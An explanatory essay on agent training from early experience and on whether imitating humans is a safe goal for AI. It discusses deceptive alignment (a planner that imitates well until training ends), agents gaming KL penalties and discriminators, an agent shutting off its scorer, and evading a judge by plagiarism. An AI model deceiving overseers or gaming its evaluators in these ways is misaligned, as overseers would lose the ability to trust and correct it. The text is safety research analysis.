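Many language models now act as agents that use websites and software tools. The model cannot work out the consequences of its actions there just by adding a token to the text. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let such an agent try actions near the expert's path and learn from the results, without computing a reward.

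The agent begins in a state from a demonstration. It proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, carries out each one, and records the next state, which might be a new page or an error message. Zhang and colleagues turn these records into training text in two ways.

In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the text of the next state from the current state and the action. It trains on its own attempts and the expert's steps, then learns through ordinary fine-tuning to copy the expert's actions. The prediction task resembles that of the forward model in Pathak and colleagues' robot experiments, except that one network both predicts states and chooses actions.

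In *self-reflection*, the agent sees the result of the expert's action next to the result of its own and explains why the expert's action was better. For example, in an online shop, the expert might click on a $15 blue shirt while the agent clicks on a $30 red one. The explanation might point out that the customer's limit was $20. The agent then trains to write this explanation and take the expert's action when it sees the original state.

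Both methods train the model to make a given text more probable, so neither scores how good an action is. This leaves the agent with no score to inflate, but it also means designers can't use one to rank new attempts. Self-reflection also assumes that the expert was right. Even if the agent's alternative was just as good, the model must still give a reason to reject it. This may be why self-reflection worked best with only two to four alternatives per state. With many more, some alternatives also led to success, and the contrast with the expert became weaker.

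The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in all eight environments. The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, which uses an F1 score for the answers.

| Environment | Fine-tuning only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (science procedures) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
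| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tools in several domains) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions that need searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also outperformed fine-tuning in every environment when tested on two other models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-reflection helped most when the agent had to satisfy several constraints at once, as in planning a trip. World modelling did well where actions had predictable results. The success rate on realistic websites remained very low.

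The extra experience could replace many demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent trained with an eighth of the demonstrations outperformed one fine-tuned on all of them, and on ALFWorld half were enough. This saves the expert work but requires an environment where the agent can try wrong actions safely, since an agent learning this way on a real shopping site might buy the wrong item.

Seeing the results of the actions was important. When the model wrote explanations for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. DPO, which used the same alternatives only as rejected examples, reached 53.1% before training collapsed.

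The agent tries only one action at a time from each of the expert's states. In the corridor, it would learn that the door at cell 2 leads to the storeroom, and perhaps why the expert walked past it, but it would not practise getting out. Reinforcement learning can provide this practice if a true reward exists. Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning in three environments where a program could check success, and agents that began with either form of early experience ended up performing better than those that began with fine-tuning alone.

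## Whether resemblance to humans is a safe goal

Most researchers use human demonstrations because they have no reward to train on. Some AI safety researchers also value demonstrations because they think a system that acts as a person would is unlikely to do something no person has ever done.

### The case for imitating people

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen (2019) proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio, and recording what they type. A learner would find the policy that best explains the typing, and its designers would freeze that policy once it was accurate enough. Many copies could then run, each much faster than human thought. Cohen hoped the copies could do enough work to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

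Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator that gained total control over humanity and then let it die out would be easy to tell from any human. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who gained it would let humanity die out. An advanced learner trained to predict human actions should imitate people well, so its training works against this outcome.

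The argument concerns supervised learning, where a system predicts what a person would do next and is corrected using a record of what the person did. Cohen and Hutter answer six objections to the argument, three of which matter most for systems that learn from demonstrations.

### Planning without human limits

People plan, so a good imitator has to learn some form of planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) worried that the imitator might learn to plan slightly differently from a person. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the imitator infers the same process without that limit. Planning as well as possible may be simpler to describe than planning with a person's shortcuts and lapses. For many goals, the best possible plan might include taking control of anyone who could interfere. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered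 and noted that small mistakes in imitation could be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. Nobody in the data took over the world to make sure a task got finished, so a model that treats people as perfect planners would predict badly. A model that plans like a human in most situations and perfectly in a few could still fit the data, but it is more complicated than one that always plans like a human.

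Krueger had answered an earlier version of this reply in the discussion of Cohen's proposal, arguing that a neural network may learn in sudden steps. It may learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and it could be dangerous in the period between.

The reply is convincing for a network that has finished training on varied human behaviour, and designers can avoid Krueger's dangerous period by not letting a half-trained network act. The reply is less convincing in situations unlike any in the data. The two kinds of planner have made the same predictions up to that point, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. The planner that switches is improbable only because it is more complex, which does not rule it out.

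### The Cartesian demon

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection in 2016. It starts from an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones, a weighting called the *universal prior*. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains that a very short program can specify a whole universe with fixed laws, in which intelligent beings may evolve. These beings might guess that someone is using such a predictor and output data that matches human behaviour. At a well-chosen moment, they would output something false that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter name the objection after Descartes, who imagined a demon producing everything he saw.

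They reply that the beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds worth influencing, and then pick the right place in it. A program that makes the same choice directly, without the beings, should be shorter and so receive more weight. If it weren't, we should also believe that a demon is producing our own experience.

This may be wrong about which program is shorter. The direct program has to specify which worlds are worth influencing, whereas the beings could work that out for themselves. Cohen and Hutter compare the two descriptions in words and do not calculate their lengths. Cole Wyeth also used to think that the universal prior is simply correct reasoning, but takes the objection more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

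There are other reasons to doubt the demon. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so strictly speaking the beings could not use it or simulate anyone who did. A real network would also have to fit the history of a universe into the computation behind one prediction. The demon is therefore a problem for the theory of ideal prediction more than for any system engineers are likely to build.

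### Deceptive alignment

A network trained to imitate people could also develop an internal planner with its own goal. If the planner has learned that training will change it when its predictions are bad, it could imitate people well until training ends and then pursue that goal. Its record in training would look the same as that of a network that only imitates people. Cohen and Hutter adapt this argument from 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which mainly concerned reinforcement learning.

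They give two reasons to doubt that it applies to imitators. The planner would need to believe that its outputs affect the world after the next training update, but it has never observed such an effect, and the belief would not improve its predictions.

The other reason is that training should gradually put the planner's parameters to other uses. To predict well, the network needs a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner is useful only for approving that part's output, and a fixed "yes" would do this just as well. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to name the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If it then trains only on pictures, it will get worse at recognising the artists.

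They acknowledge that this second argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. It gives a reason to expect the planner to fade but no estimate of how quickly, so the planner might outlast training. The first argument is weaker for language models because, to predict text about AI, a model may learn how developers train and release networks.

Both arguments also assume that the system only predicts. A reinforcement learning agent sees the effects of its actions and earns more reward by planning ahead. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, and they consider such agents a serious danger.

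### Predicting people and optimising resemblance

GAIL and RARO fall partly on each side of that contrast. They are meant to produce human-like behaviour, but they train the agent to find whatever earns the highest score.

Suppose a person answers 1% of messages with "I see" and otherwise writes replies that each have a probability of at most 0.01%. A system that samples from an accurate prediction of the person's replies says "I see" about once in a hundred replies. An agent rewarded with the log-probability of its reply under the same prediction, with no bonus for variety, says it every time. The person might have given any one of those replies, but nobody gives the same reply to every message.

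A discriminator that keeps training would correct this. Once the agent always says "I see", the discriminator's best output for that reply is 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 1%, so the agent has to try something else. However, the discriminator can only correct differences it detects, and training pushes the agent toward the ones it misses, as happened when language models learned to write longer answers.

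Many systems combine a separate reward with a penalty for differing from a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the penalty commonly used for language models, the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over the agent's own behaviour, of log(agent's probability / model's probability). An agent can be close to the model without being close to the person the model imitates. If the person never opens a certain door and the model gives opening it a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

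Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem can be much worse when something new happens. Their proof uses the same ideal predictor as the Cartesian demon argument.

1. Take any program that describes the person. Another program, only slightly longer, behaves identically until some event E and then maximises the agent's reward.
2. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of data from before E can reduce the weight of one relative to the other.
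3. When E happens, the agent starts to maximise reward. If the switching programs have a millionth of the total weight, the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of a million, about 13.8, however long the agent continues.

A system that only sampled from the predictor would switch about once in a million times, but a reward-seeking agent can switch every time and incur the penalty only once. More data helps very little, because the complexity of describing the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

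The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and was also the model the teacher had to stay close to, with a total KL divergence of at most 10 or 20 per conversation.

With the looser limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The short turns also left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came at the start, because silence is easy to predict once a conversation has gone quiet. With the tighter limit, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged Mixtral's original teaching better than the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one.

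A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that the model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can, with little divergence, turn an imitation model towards simple behaviour that people don't show. It does not test the whole theorem, since the simplicity of silence did not result from its high reward. The agent was also rewarded for tone, and resemblance to humans served only as a constraint.

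An agent that acts in the world might also influence the system that scores it. In the discussion of his 2019 proposal, Cohen first wrote that an agent trained against a discriminator would have an incentive to take over the world and shut the discriminator off. He then largely withdrew this, because in current versions the agent has no belief that the discriminator's output depends on the state of the world. He thought the incentive might return in other designs. When a robot is scored from camera images, the discriminator's output does depend on the state of the world. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a system that is meant to put food in a room but instead makes an object that looks like a sandwich to the camera. A robot could raise its resemblance score in the same way.

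Cohen and Hutter's argument supports resemblance to humans as a goal, because an agent that truly matched human behaviour would be as safe as the people it matched. But the argument doesn't show that training an agent to maximise a measure of resemblance will produce such an agent.

### An imitator that asks for help

A more cautious imitation model could avoid the problem with new events. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that keeps several models of the person.

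1. Select the models that the data makes reasonably probable.
2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
3. Act with these probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

Suppose one model of the corridor expert gives moving right a probability of 0.9, staying 0.1 and entering the storeroom 0. Another gives the same actions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest values for each action are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 30% of the time and never enters the storeroom on its own.

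Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event is unlikely when the person acts, its probability when the imitator acts also has an upper limit, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time. In a simulated travel agency with fussy clients, the imitator started with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help in an average of 487 out of 32,768 time steps, and no client left. The guarantee requires that the starting models include the person's true policy and that the imitator's selection of models be broad enough to keep it.

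Under the same conditions, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the person. But they knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model. Several networks trained on the same data could stand in for the set of models, but they might all make the same mistake, as DRIL's clones seem to have done when the racing car left the track.

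### Choosing which similarities count

Alignment researcher Jessica Taylor suggested in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016) that when full imitation is too hard, an imitator should be scored more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that matter most.

One version is *moment matching*, which reproduces only chosen averages of human behaviour. In Taylor's example, a person answers questions with numbers. The predictor learns to output a Gaussian (a bell curve) that gives the person's answers high probability, and the system draws its own answers from that curve. This imitates only the mean and variance of the person's answers.

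Suppose a doctor, asked how many milligrams of a drug to give, answers 0 half of the time and 10 the other half. These answers have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and so does the best-fitting Gaussian. But about 16% of the Gaussian's answers are above 10 and another 16% are below 0, and the doctor never gives such answers. The Gaussian's most likely answers are close to 5, which may be useless as a dose.

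Taylor also described a version based on inverse reinforcement learning. The predictor outputs a reward function, and the system models the person as an imperfect agent that pursues this reward. The system then imitates the person by running that agent. This approach matches how often the person moves between states with different features, much as Abbeel and Ng's method matches feature totals.

A third option adds two scores, such as the probability given to the person's actions and the closeness of the averages. If each is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a predictor can do no better than report the true distribution, then so is their sum. The second score changes which errors matter most without changing the ideal answer. The problem in the drug example was that the predictor could output only bell curves. A predictor that could also output two separate doses would give the doctor's answers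 a higher probability and match their mean and variance as well as a bell curve does.

Taylor was unsure how safe this approach was. A system that does a task differently from a person may be doing it dangerously. The inverse reinforcement learning version could also push its inferred reward to an extreme that the person would never choose. Taylor suggested looking for a realistic case of this.

### Meeting the agent halfway

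Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a failure that can occur even when the score covers all behaviour. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can also stack them, but it takes ten seconds, and it can knock the pile over exactly as the person sometimes does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

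With an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the robot's behaviour and the person's. This divergence is 0.66 for a robot that stacks the blocks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, but 0.59 for one that always fails. The robot that always fails is therefore closer to the person by this measure, because the person never stacks slowly, even though the designers would prefer slow success.

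Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to change too. The participants are Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI being trained; and Eva, another AI that judges them.

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva guesses which attempt came from whom.
3. Arthur learns to look like Hugh.
4. Hugh learns to look like Arthur, but must always complete the task.

In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then match a successful attempt, and failing would distinguish him from Hugh. The purpose is to find a way of doing the task that Hugh accepts and Arthur can manage, without training Arthur to pursue any result in the world. The procedure gets stuck if no such way exists, for example if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl.

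Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. In a video game, she may have learned that only humans collect stars, because Arthur can't. Arbital suggests that Hugh should then stop collecting them. In real use, the system would usually carry out Arthur's action, pausing occasionally for a round in which Eva tries to tell the two apart.

All of this relies on Eva being able to tell success from failure. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a judge understands grammar but not content, the agent learns only to write grammatical answers. Even a judge more intelligent than the agent may miss some bad actions, because they are easier to do than to detect. For example, a system asked to write a novel could copy an existing one and reword it slightly. One suggestion is to make the system report which works it drew on, but specifying such a report for every kind of misconduct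 is hard.

The same weakness limits the protection against disasters. Christiano argues that Hugh would almost never cause a disaster, so Eva could treat signs of one as evidence that Arthur acted rather than Hugh, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid causing one. This works only for disasters Eva can recognise. He also notes that experiments with similar methods show that Eva and Arthur need to be kept at roughly the same level of ability.

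### Human faults and steps beyond human ability

A faithful imitator also copies people's flaws. Taylor and colleagues write that people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". Even a decent person may behave badly with unusual power or under unusual pressure. Cohen's fast-running copies would be in a position that no demonstrator had been in, so the recordings could not show how they would behave.

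Accurate imitation may also require a lot of resources. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai argued that a safe imitator has to model people in detail, including habits unrelated to the task, because nobody knows which details can be left out. An agent trained on rewards can ignore whatever does not help it. Dangerous agents might therefore be built before safe imitators could prevent them. Cohen replied that an agent able to take over the world would also need a good model of how people think strategically. Dai answered that such an agent, unlike a safe imitator, could still manage with a very rough model of human values.

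Imitation alone also keeps an agent near the level of its demonstrators. Christiano suggests raising that level by letting the demonstrator use AI tools and training the next system on what they achieve together. According to Arbital, the result could far exceed unaided human ability. But the demonstrator still has to judge whether the tools' contributions are good, and when nobody understands a plan, comparing it with earlier behaviour cannot show whether it is good. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology. A learned copy of its supervisor could not evaluate an idea expressed in terms the supervisor does not understand. The designers would need another standard, such as an experiment, a proof or a measured result, and optimising for it brings back the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

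In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that safety may not require human-like motives. A system could have strange motives and still be safe if it followed instructions and reliably refused opportunities to seize power. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person would but are still reliable enough for many uses. He accepts that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems more intelligent than people.
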